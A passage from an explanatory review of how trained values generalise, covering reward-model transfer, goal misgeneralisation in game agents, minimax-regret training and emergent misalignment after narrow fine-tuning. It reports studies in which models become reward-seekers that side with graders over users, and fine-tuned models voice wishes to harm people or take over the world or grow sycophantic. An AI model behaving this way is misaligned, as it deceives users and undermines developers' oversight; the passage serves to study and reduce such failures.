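Shrinking the update helped only up to a point. Halving it left the student 17 points below its teacher on HelpSteer3 itself. With Qwen, stopping early, scaling the update down and using fewer parameters all made transfer to Anthropic Helpful worse. The weakest of the three anchoring settings tested worked best, and it let the internal features move the most. The size of the update evidently matters less than what it changes.

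Poor transfer also made reward models worse at choosing responses. In one test, Llama reward models had to pick the best of four answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Those trained on UltraFeedback succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 45% for those trained on HelpSteer3 and 44% for those trained on Anthropic Helpful. With anchoring, the rates were 55%, 49% and 45%, respectively.

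### Good results from few labels

None of this implies that developers need many labels. Galatolo and Beloucif used only 500 in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026). They recorded a language model's internal activity as it processed the chosen and rejected responses, and trained a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activity) to tell the two apart. They then used the probe to label up to 50,000 more pairs and trained the language model on those labels.

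On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the probe agreed with the original labels only about 60% of the time, but human annotators agreed with one another only slightly more often, about 63% of the time.

The main comparison used DPO on HH-RLHF, with another language model as judge. When both methods had 500 labels, the probe-trained model beat the model trained directly on the labels in four of five cases. It still won in four of five when the directly trained model had 1,000 labels, but lost in all five when that model had 2,500. Using 500 labels with a large stock of unlabelled pairs was therefore about as effective as using 1,000 to 2,500 labels alone.

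Galatolo and Beloucif make a stronger claim for IPO, the method with a squared loss. On HH-RLHF, three of the five IPO models trained on probe labels beat models trained on 50,000 original labels. A small test with human judges gave the same result for the one IPO model it included. But on the two other datasets, IPO with probe labels did worse than IPO with *random* labels in all ten comparisons. Something other than label quality seems to have determined those outcomes, so the DPO results are more reliable.

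The main experiments were in-distribution because the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts. They also didn't test narrow feedback. Although there were few labels, the 50,000 pairs covered everything in the dataset, and the probe only had to extend the labels to those pairs.

A second study cut the number of prompts as well. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, looked for prompts that would teach a model most. They had a language model write five responses to each prompt, scored them with an existing reward model, and calculated

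preference variance = average of (σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) − ½)² over all pairs of responses

If all five responses get similar scores, the variance is close to zero. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when every preference is certain. Guo and colleagues prove that a prompt's effect on the model during DPO training is at most proportional to the cube root of this variance, calculated with the model's own implied rewards. The model can therefore learn little from a prompt such as "Are you an AI assistant?", because most responses to it are much the same.

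They then trained Llama on the tenth of UltraFeedback's prompts with the highest variance. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat, rose from 24.2% to 37.0%, compared with 36.4% after training on the full set. Adjusted for answer length, the win rates were 34.3% with the selected tenth and 32.5% with the full set.

Selection may not fully explain this striking result, because the experiment did not include a randomly chosen tenth for comparison. Both runs made two passes over their data, so the full-set model also took about ten times as many steps and may have suffered more from over-optimisation. In a separate experiment, training on the high-variance half of the data scored 1.3 points higher on the length-adjusted score than training on a random half. Guo and colleagues describe the labels as human, but GPT-4 produced them. The reward model used to pick the prompts had also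 been trained on many comparisons.

The test prompts came from outside UltraFeedback, so this was a test of transfer, but a mild one. Both benchmarks consist of general requests much like the training prompts, and the researchers didn't deliberately change the situation.

Selecting by variance could even remove the cases that matter most. Suppose the shop's reward model gives 2 points for politeness and 2 for honesty. For a question about a parcel, a polite and correct reply scores 4 and a curt and wrong one scores 0, so the variance is 0.23. For the question about the guarantee, a polite but false reply and a curt but true one both score 2, so the variance is zero. The method would keep the parcel question and discard the guarantee question, which is the distinguishing case, because the reward model hadn't learned which reply was better.

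### Judgements that come with reasons

A comparison records which response was better but not why. If a labeller of the shop's 200 chats had added "because the date was right", the reason would have been clear.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested this idea with simulated robot arms. Each scene had two cubes, and the preferred behaviour was always to handle the larger one. In the pick-up task, the larger cube was always red during training, so a reward model could fit every comparison using either size or colour. For the test, the researchers swapped the colours.

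Their method, ReCouPLe, turns the written reason into a direction among the reward model's features. It splits each score into a part that lies along this direction and a remainder. In the stricter of its two versions, training makes the first part predict the preference and penalises any difference in the remainder. (Another term stops the reason from taking over the whole score.) In the shop's example, the main terms of the loss on each comparison would be

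−log σ(*b*) + λ*a*²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The ordinary loss, −log σ(*a* + *b*), depended only on the sum. This one raises the points for honesty, *b*, and holds the points for politeness, *a*, near zero. The difference *b* − *a* grows, and the reward model learns to prefer the honest reply about the guarantee from chats that never mentioned guarantees.

A reward model trained on the picking task without reasons scored 54.0% when the colours were swapped. ReCouPLe scored 82.0%, and 78.3% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. The gap between 54.0% and 78.3% slightly overstates the effect of the reasons, because ReCouPLe also learned from a second task, in which the larger cube was blue. An ordinary reward model trained on both tasks scored 60.0%.

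The researchers also varied the number of comparisons. These are the scores on the picking task after training on both tasks:

| Comparisons per task | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57.3% | 73.3% |
| 500 | 62.7% | 82.0% |
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 69.3% | 91.3% |

Two hundred comparisons with reasons worked better than 2,000 without. Most of the extra comparisons only repeated the link between size and colour.

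Training on more varied tasks also helped. In a version where the reward model saw camera images, training on the picking task alone gave a score of 16.7% with the colours swapped, far below chance, so the model was mostly choosing by colour. Training on four tasks, two with a larger red cube and two with a larger blue one, raised the score to 53.3% without reasons and 96.0% with them. The four tasks also had four times as many comparisons, but judging by the table, the extra comparisons alone would probably not have produced this improvement.

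How the reward model uses the reasons also matters. A simpler method kept the ordinary loss and added a second one, which trained a separate score along the reason's direction to predict the preference. This did not stop the main score from relying on colour, and the method reached 62.0%, compared with 82.0% for ReCouPLe. A program wrote all the reasons, and they were always correct. Real labellers may give a reason that sounds good instead of their actual one, and the same procedure would then teach the reward model the wrong value.

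Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained one language model to write short stories and another to plan research experiments. A stronger model stood in for a scarce human expert and gave each sample a detailed critique and a score. A weaker reward model learned to reproduce the critiques, and the researchers updated it with fresh ones during training. For research plans, this method achieved the full gain from direct expert scoring with a tenth as many expert judgements. For stories, it achieved about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer.

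Reward models that learned only from the expert's scores were much less robust, meaning they were less accurate as the responses of the model in training changed, and over-optimisation set in sooner. The test prompts were of the same kind as the training prompts, so the critiques' effect in unfamiliar situations is unknown. In the version of their method that put the feedback in the reward model's prompt, Ye and Benton also tried choosing the samples on which the reward model was most uncertain, or those on which its scores differed most from the expert's. Neither worked better than choosing at random, which is another reason for caution about using a reward model's own scores to select feedback.

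### Deep values and surface features

When the data fit two explanations equally well, the outcome depends on which one a model tends to favour. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured this tendency in nine language models.

The researchers showed each model a series of choices by an imaginary user between two AI assistants. The preferred assistant always had the same moral value and the same surface feature. For example, the user might always choose an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. The test question then swapped the features, and the model had to predict whether the user would choose harm avoidance with informal writing or fairness with formal writing. The deep value generalisation rate is the share of predictions that follow the value.

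The average rate was 0.30, compared with 0.50 for guessing, and all nine models were below 0.50. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. The number of examples made almost no difference, with rates of 0.31, 0.30 and 0.30 for 5, 20 and 40 examples. This is consistent with the shop example, because every additional example pairs the same value with the same feature.

Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the rate only to 0.33, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 0.25. The models mentioned the surface features in many of their written explanations. They could recognise the values well enough when the researchers named them, but they seem to have difficulty working out from the choices which value the user cares about.

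A low rate isn't simply a mistake, because the user's choices fit both explanations, and someone who always picks formal writing may really care about formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept this, and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the rates themselves. They also chose a worst case, in which the value and the feature always appear together. In real feedback, some comparisons would usually separate the two.

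The main limitation is that the models were given the examples in the prompt, not fine-tuned on them, so the benchmark doesn't measure what heavy training on such data would do. It does provide evidence about how models behave before such training. If a model already tends to explain choices by their surface features, uninformative comparisons won't correct that tendency. But the newest of the nine models dates from April 2025, and later models may have a different tendency.

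### New judges

Reward models also have to predict the preferences of people who labelled none of their training data. OpenAI tested this for InstructGPT in 2022 by dividing its labellers into five groups, training reward models on four and testing them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the new labellers' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers whose data they were trained on. A separate set of labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original labellers did.

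A loss of 2.8 points is small, but the new judges differed only modestly from the original ones. All five groups had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, and the separate set came from the same suppliers. The test shows that the reward models hadn't just learned the quirks of individual labellers, but not how they would do with people whose tastes differ from those of the whole pool.

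Galatolo and Beloucif studied a wider range of people using PRISM, a dataset that records each annotator's background. They grouped its conversations by the annotators' location and age. In pretrained models, chosen and rejected responses produced clearly different average activity, as they did for standard datasets. In the publicly released versions, which had already had preference training, the difference was much smaller or absent for PRISM, although preference training had increased it for standard datasets.

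If this holds generally, training on one population's preferences may weaken the features a model needs to learn another's. But the evidence is mostly visual. The researchers compared plots of the activity and did not measure how much worse the trained models predicted each group's choices.

They also tried to adapt models to one group, people aged 18 to 24 in Africa. They trained a probe on 500 of the group's labels, used it to label about 27,000 pairs from all of PRISM, and compared models trained on those labels with models trained on all the group's own labels. In six of eight combinations of model and training method, the model trained on the probe's labels gave answers closer in meaning to those the group had preferred (the paper's text gives seven, but its figures show six). The largest improvement was 29%. In the other two combinations, both using DPO, the model trained on the probe's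 labels did worse by 3% or less.

This is encouraging for groups that can supply only a few hundred judgements. But an answer can resemble a preferred one without being what the group would choose, and no one in the groups judged the results. The probe-trained models also learned from a much wider set of conversations, so their advantage may have come from that breadth as much as from the probe.

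## Reinforcement learning experiments that vary the range of training situations

When a reward model trained on one dataset does badly on another, the prompts, the style of the responses and the labellers' standards have usually all changed at once. Small game-like environments avoid this problem. Researchers write the reward, so they know the intended goal. A program generates the training situations, called levels, so researchers can make exactly 2% of them distinguishing cases without changing anything else. The agents learn by trial and error, and their neural networks are small enough that a study can train a great many of them.

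In these games, a learned value is the goal an agent's behaviour appears to serve. In a new kind of level, an agent may do badly because it gets stuck or dies, or it may skilfully reach the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) called skilful pursuit of the wrong goal "goal misgeneralisation" and gave the first experimental demonstrations of it.

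### Coins, cheese and monsters

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

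The layouts of the training levels varied so much that agents had to learn general skills for handling obstacles, and those skills carried over to the new levels. But the coin was still always at the end of the level, so the varied layouts did not help agents distinguish the two, just as chats from hotels and banks would not have helped distinguish politeness from honesty in the customer-service example. Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels made agents miss it far less often, and larger shares reduced the misses further.

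An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes hit it by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Agents trained only on levels with the coin at the end hit it slightly more often than that, so they were not completely indifferent to it.

In a second experiment, the researchers placed a piece of cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner of a maze, and made the region larger from one run to the next. Agents trained on larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. A likely reason is that an agent heading for the corner often comes across the cheese when it is only a few squares from the corner. If so, the number of training cases that distinguish the two goals matters less than that number multiplied by the reward the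 agent loses in each case by pursuing the wrong goal.

Sometimes two goals fit the training equally well. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward did not favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learns.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) varied the range of situations less directly in *Goal Misgeneralization*. In their gridworld (a game played on a grid of squares), an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy a monster on contact but earn no points. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

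The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so the agent trained on 25-step episodes rarely encountered situations without them. In the longer test, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and it collected fewer apples than the agent trained on 200 steps. The agent trained on 100 steps had encountered situations without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200. The 25-step episodes contained some evidence about the right goal, because only apples, not shields, earned points, but this was not enough because an agent that always preferred shields would still have scored well.

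In another of their games, the agent's own actions changed its situation. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. While the agent was clumsy, any improvement in chopping increased its reward, and feedback from this period covered everything it had encountered so far. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees and went through a long period of almost no reward before it learned to leave some standing.

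### A loss too small to notice

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out how rare distinguishing cases have to be before an agent can get away with ignoring them. Their main quantity is regret:

regret in a level = best expected reward attainable there − the agent's expected reward there

The total reward in any level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a share α of the training levels are distinguishing cases, and training stops when the agent's average regret is at most ε. An agent that pursues the rival goal perfectly has no regret in the other levels, where the two goals agree, and regret of at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average regret in training is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training can therefore stop with an agent that has learned the wrong goal. If a share β of the levels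 in deployment are distinguishing cases, and pursuing the rival goal can lead to regret above C in each, the agent's average regret in deployment may exceed βC.

For example, suppose distinguishing cases make up 1% of training, and an agent that ignores them loses one unit of reward each time. Its average loss in training is 0.01, which is too small to matter if training stops within 0.02 of the best possible result. If distinguishing cases make up 90% of the cases in deployment, the same agent loses an average of 0.9.

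Giving the distinguishing cases more weight can raise the average loss above the threshold of 0.02. If each distinguishing case has weight *w* and every other case has weight 1, the average loss is *w*α / (*w*α + 1 − α). A tenfold weight raises it from 0.01 to about 0.09, and a weight of just over two would have been enough to exceed the threshold.

| Share of distinguishing cases | Loss with weight 1 | Loss with weight 10 | Loss with weight 100 |
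|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.001% | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

So heavy weighting can make a learned value more robust if it falls on the distinguishing cases. If the other 99% of cases had received the tenfold weight instead, the loss from ignoring the distinguishing cases would have shrunk to 0.001. In the customer-service example, a weight of 100 on the 20 comparisons where honesty and politeness conflicted would have given them 91% of the total weight.

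With 10,000 judgements, a tenfold weight on 1% of them reduces the effective sample size to about 6,000, and any mistakes among the weighted judgements count ten times as much. For cases as rare as one in 100,000, the weight would have to be about 2,000. Weights lose much of their effect in very long training runs, but the problem here arises because training stops early.

The theorem shows only that a misguided agent can pass. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they do not model which agent training will find. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives a reason to expect the misguided one. Its theory predicts that agents start with simple behaviour that has high regret and move to more complex behaviour with low regret. Training in a gridworld followed this pattern, with regret falling in sudden steps. "Go to the corner" is a simpler rule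 than "find the cheese", so an agent may well learn it first. A developer who sees the average reward level off could then mistake a pause between two steps for the end of training.

### Training on the levels that go worst

A developer who chooses weights by hand has to know which cases are the distinguishing ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a training objective, minimax expected regret, that doesn't require this knowledge. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to make that worst case as small as possible. For example, if the agent heads for the corner regardless of where the cheese is, the adversary can simply choose levels with the cheese somewhere else.

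They prove that an agent within ε of the best result on this objective has an average regret of at most ε under any mix of levels. Because the agent can see the whole level, an ideal agent would have no regret in any level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore on average over any mix of them. The guarantee is looser if the agent can see only part of the level, or if the adversary fails to find the worst levels.

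Choosing the levels with the lowest reward would not work as well. If a wall completely encloses the cheese, every agent scores zero, so an adversary that minimizes reward would keep choosing that level even though agents can't learn anything from it. An adversary that maximizes regret would not choose it, because the regret in that level is also zero.

The researchers tested two existing methods that approximate the objective. Robust prioritised level replay (PLR⊥) draws levels from the ordinary training mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest regret for the agent to train on. It can only replay levels it has already drawn, so it is close to repeating the important cases. ACCEL does the same but also randomly changes the stored levels and keeps the variants with high regret, which gives the agent new cases similar to the important ones.

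Both methods need an estimate of the best attainable reward. The researchers used either the highest reward any agent had earned in a level so far during training, or the exact answer from a program that solved the level. They compared these methods with ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for reference. Within each comparison, the agents trained for the same number of steps, whatever the mix of levels.

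In one task the cheese was usually in the top left corner of a maze, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the most complicated task, the agent earned reward only by opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in most training levels, so collecting as many as possible was a good habit, but it became a bad one in test levels with ten keys and three chests.

| Task | Share at which ordinary training succeeded | Regret-based training |
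|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | about 10% | Every version succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | about 1% | Succeeded at some shares where ordinary training failed |
| Keys and chests | about 10% | ACCEL with exact regret succeeded at 0.001%; ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training |

Below these shares, ordinary training produced agents that did well in familiar levels but competently pursued the wrong goal in unfamiliar ones. The required share differed tenfold between tasks, so neither 1% nor 10% is a general rule. Training for much longer helped slightly in the dish task, which is consistent with the problem coming from stopping training too soon.

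The regret-based methods worked by increasing the share of distinguishing levels the agents trained on. They worked less well when those levels were very rare. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, PLR⊥ draws 100,000 levels on average before it finds one to replay. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three tasks whenever the share of distinguishing levels was above zero. When the share was zero, it succeeded only if the researchers allowed changes that could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

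The failure with keys and chests came from inaccurate regret estimates. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent rarely earns a high reward there by chance. The highest reward earned so far is therefore well below the best attainable one, and the method underestimates regret in the levels it needs. ACCEL's greater freedom to choose levels seems to have made this worse.

### Strategies that work everywhere

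All this assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge may not hold outside their games. If the reward is wrong there, more variety can favour another unintended goal, seeking reward for its own sake. A reward-seeking model works out what will earn a high score, for example by considering what the grader wants, and acts on the answer.

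Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

Arithmetic shows why this might happen. Suppose a developer can run only 1,000 batches of training, and each batch in which a strategy earns reward raises the odds of the model using it by 1%. If all the batches come from one game, the odds of using a strategy that works only in that game grow about 21,000-fold. If the batches come equally from 100 games, a strategy that works in only one of them earns reward in just ten batches, and its odds rise by about 10%. A strategy that works in every game is still reinforced by all 1,000 batches, provided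 that what the model learns in one game carries over fully to the rest.

*Physics of RL*, an online post with a related toy model, gives two conditions under which enough variety in training environments makes reward-seeking dominant, even if it was very rare at the start. Reasoning about reward has to give the model some advantage in skill on average, and it has to carry over between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments this takes. The toy model treats every response as either reward-seeking or not, and it assumes that getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't help a reward-seeker do the same task. The post calls such assumptions unrealistic and advises readers not to take the details too seriously.

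The intended goal may also be a strategy that works everywhere. "Find the cheese" succeeds in every maze, while "go to the corner" succeeds only in some. Varied training should therefore favour both the intended goal and reward-seeking over narrow habits. As long as the reward is accurate, it can't favour one of the two over the other, because they lead to the same actions. They lead to different actions only where the reward is wrong, and there training favours the reward-seeker. Minimax regret doesn't prevent this, since it measures regret by the same reward. A perfect reward-seeker has no regret in any level, so the adversary would never find a level that exposes it.

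For the shop's assistant, such a case would be a conversation in which a customer is mistaken about her guarantee and the reward model gives higher scores to replies that don't correct her. Training on more of these conversations would strengthen the wrong behaviour unless someone corrected the scores first.

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning makes language models more reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run. They trained each version on invented documents in which its grader and its users or developers wanted different things. Versions from later in the run sided with the grader more often. However, vigji (2026) did not find the effect in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, which used the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement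 learning.

Neither experiment varied the range of tasks. A later version of o3 has had more training of every kind and has moved further from its starting point, so the result can't show whether variety was responsible.

### From small agents to language models

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten example dialogues in which the model evaluates an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6 by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had two unknowns. Gopher did well with one or three unknowns, but when there were none it asked pointless questions, such as "What's 6?" None of the examples called for an immediate answer. Because the examples were in the prompt, the experiment does not show what fine-tuning on them would do.

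They also count InstructGPT as a case, because OpenAI wanted it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but its behaviour fits the goal of being informative even when that is harmful. This case is less clear-cut, since OpenAI put helpfulness first in its training feedback, and that feedback may have taught the behaviour directly.

The most important difference between the two kinds of system is that a game-playing agent begins with no useful behaviour, whereas a language model already behaves in many ways before reinforcement learning begins. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicted how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning from how common each behaviour was after supervised fine-tuning and how much better than average it scored. It fitted one constant to a single run and compared the predictions with results from 318 runs. Changes to the reward accurately predicted the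 suppression of misbehaviour.

In the simplest form of the rule, each batch changes the log odds of a behaviour in proportion to its average advantage in reward. Suppose the intended behaviour has an advantage of one unit in 1% of cases and none in the rest, for an average of 0.01. If the model starts out showing the intended behaviour 1% of the time, the log odds must rise by 4.6 for it to reach 50%. With a proportionality constant of 1, this takes about 460 batches. Giving the 1% of cases where the behaviour has an advantage ten times the weight reduces this to about 50. A model that already showed the intended behaviour half the time would need none.

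The shares from the maze experiments therefore don't transfer to language models. A model that starts with a strong lean towards honesty may need far fewer distinguishing cases than an agent trained from scratch, and one that leans towards dishonesty may need more. The reason rare cases go unlearned should transfer, because the theorem depends only on average rewards and on when training stops.

The regret-based methods would be harder to apply to language models. In a maze, a program can put the cheese anywhere and still compute exactly what the agent should do. For a language model, someone has to think of the situation, write a realistic prompt and decide which reply is better. Estimating regret is also risky when the reward comes from a reward model. If the reward model gave a nonsensical reply a very high score, that score would count as the best attainable for the prompt. The estimated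 regret would then stay high, and training would keep reusing the prompt until the language model learned to write nonsense.

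## Language models fine-tuned on narrow data

Businesses often fine-tune a finished assistant for one job, such as writing code or answering questions about investments. They want it to learn the job and keep its existing values. The training examples rarely test those values, so whether the model keeps them depends mostly on how it generalises.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

In 2025, a team led by Jan Betley fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. When the team asked it questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. A copy trained on secure code did not, which suggests that the flaws, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the change. The team called the result emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on bad examples from a narrow domain.

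The headline rate of misaligned answers was 20%, but Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that this came from eight questions the original team had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 7.5% of the time after training on insecure code and 0.2% of the time after training on secure code. The effect varied widely between questions. On a question about its wishes, the insecure-code model averaged 66 out of 100 for alignment, 32 points below the secure-code model. On a question from a user who had had enough of her husband, the gap was 2 points. The insecure-code model also did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, answering 63.5% correctly,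 compared with 83.0% for the secure-code model.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports the same effect after training on wrong answers in domains other than code, and also after reinforcement learning. The researchers found a feature in the model's internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less misaligned.

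### Why a broad change can be easier than a narrow one

A model could fit the insecure-code examples by learning only to write bad code. Experts surveyed before the first results came out did not predict a broad change in the model's behavior.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared the general and narrow solutions. They found that training on different harmful datasets shifted models' internal activity in the same direction, and that this direction controlled general misalignment. A model could learn a separate direction for the narrow solution if the researchers added a KL penalty to the training loss. The general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one, and its fit worsened less when it was perturbed. It also had more influence on the model's behaviour on pretraining text. They conclude that training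 tends to find the general solution because it is more efficient and more stable.

For example, suppose training has to raise the log odds of dangerous advice on medical questions by 4, and the model has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. The first affects the answers to all questions with a strength of 3, and the second affects only medical answers, with a strength of 1. Any solution must satisfy 3*a* + *b* = 4.

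| Solution | *a* | *b* | Size of update | Rise on medical questions | Rise on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.26 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Narrow | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The size of the update is the distance the two numbers move, √(*a*² + *b*²). If all the examples are medical, each training step moves *a* three times as far as *b*, so training ends at the broad solution. The narrow solution needs an update three times as large as the broad one. It becomes the better choice only if something penalises changes to the model's answers on non-medical questions, as a suitable KL penalty can.

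In this example, limiting the size of the update would favour the broad solution. The strength of 3 is an assumption, but Soligo and colleagues' finding about pretraining text gives some reason to think general directions are stronger.

### Stopping early and the size of the update

Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They had each model complete 240 unfinished sentences and compared its completions with those of a copy trained on secure code. One sentence was about what the model would do if someone betrayed its trust. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the one trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

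Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned in both of their training runs. Three others did so in only one run. The first two are both very large, but the correlation with size is based on only a few models above 200 billion parameters.

The low rate of two in 12 is for models fine-tuned on insecure code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect with other harmful datasets in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched to reckless medical advice, all 12 of their models became misaligned.

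Their most useful finding is that the models usually learned most of the task before becoming misaligned. The researchers saved each model every few steps and looked for the last version that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. On average, this version had already learned 93% of the task. DeepSeek-V3.1 was still safe after 8 of 40 steps, by which time it had learned 93% of the task in one run and all of it in the other. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and gave up no more than 10% of the task.

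The researchers could not save GPT-4o partway through fine-tuning, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This removed 76.5% of the alignment gap and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Early stopping worked much less well for medical advice. Misalignment appeared after an average of 39% of the training progress, and no model could retain 90% of its task performance without becoming misaligned. Part of the reason is that the test asked about harm and safety, which are close to the subject of the training data, so some of the misalignment had barely spread beyond that subject. Still, developers can't rely on early stopping when they teach a model something close to a value it should keep.

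"Safe" here means only that a statistical test found no significant difference, and such a test can miss a small one. Choosing when to stop also requires testing for the problem throughout training, so early stopping protects only against problems that someone thought to test for. When the researchers used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

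Stopping early and lowering the learning rate both make the update smaller, but a small update isn't enough in itself. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a lower limit on how much fine-tuning on a few examples changes a model's answers elsewhere:

change elsewhere ≥ constant · (γ · e / σ)²

Here e is how much the answers to the training examples must change, and σ is the largest effect that a step of fixed size can have on those answers. The overlap, γ, is the smallest effect that a step of that size can have on answers to other questions, if the step is in a direction that the examples can push the model. In the medical example, e is 4, σ is 3.16 and γ is 2.85, so the bracketed term is 3.6, the same as the rise on other questions in the table.

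The limit has no separate term for how far the parameters move, so a developer who fits the examples completely gets at least this much change elsewhere, however small the update. The proof assumes a squared-error loss and a model that stays close to its starting point, and the experiments used only simple models. The limit also weakens as the number of examples grows, because more examples give more directions to push in, and one of them may have little effect elsewhere.

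If spread depends on how much the model learns, stopping halfway should halve both, and early stopping should be a poor bargain. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, provide a possible explanation for why it can be a good one. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe or sycophantic advice about one subject, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared on other subjects. The two rates followed a simple pattern:

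probit(rate elsewhere) ≈ c + s · probit(rate in the training domain)

The probit converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. For each pair of subjects, the models fell on roughly the same line. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large parameters mostly moved a model along the line and left the slope, s, about the same.

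Suppose s is 0.6, a typical value for unsafe advice, and c is −1.5.

| Unsafe answers in the training domain | Unsafe answers elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 99% | 46% |

Raising the rate in the training domain from 90% to 99% doubles the rate in other domains. A developer who stopped at 90% would lose about a tenth of the performance on the task but avoid half of the spread to other domains. Something similar may have happened in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, although they trained on code and measured the task differently.

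In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that in most cases misalignment kept growing as the training loss fell. None of the 29 learning-rate schedules they tested produced a better-aligned model that fitted the data equally well.

Choosing which parts of the model to change worked better. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers, the slope from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when they trained only the first three. Training the last layers also gave a lower slope across all ten pairs of unsafe-advice subjects. This agrees with the anchoring experiments on reward models, where shrinking the update helped less than controlling what it changed.

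Sycophancy, by contrast, appeared about as often on new subjects as on the one in the training data, whichever layers the researchers trained. This is discouraging for the shop, whose assistant agrees with mistaken customers.

### Odd data and fragile effects

Even harmless training data can have broad effects. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds. In conversations unrelated to birds, the model then behaved as though it were the 19th century and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. They call this weird generalisation and regard emergent misalignment as one case of it.

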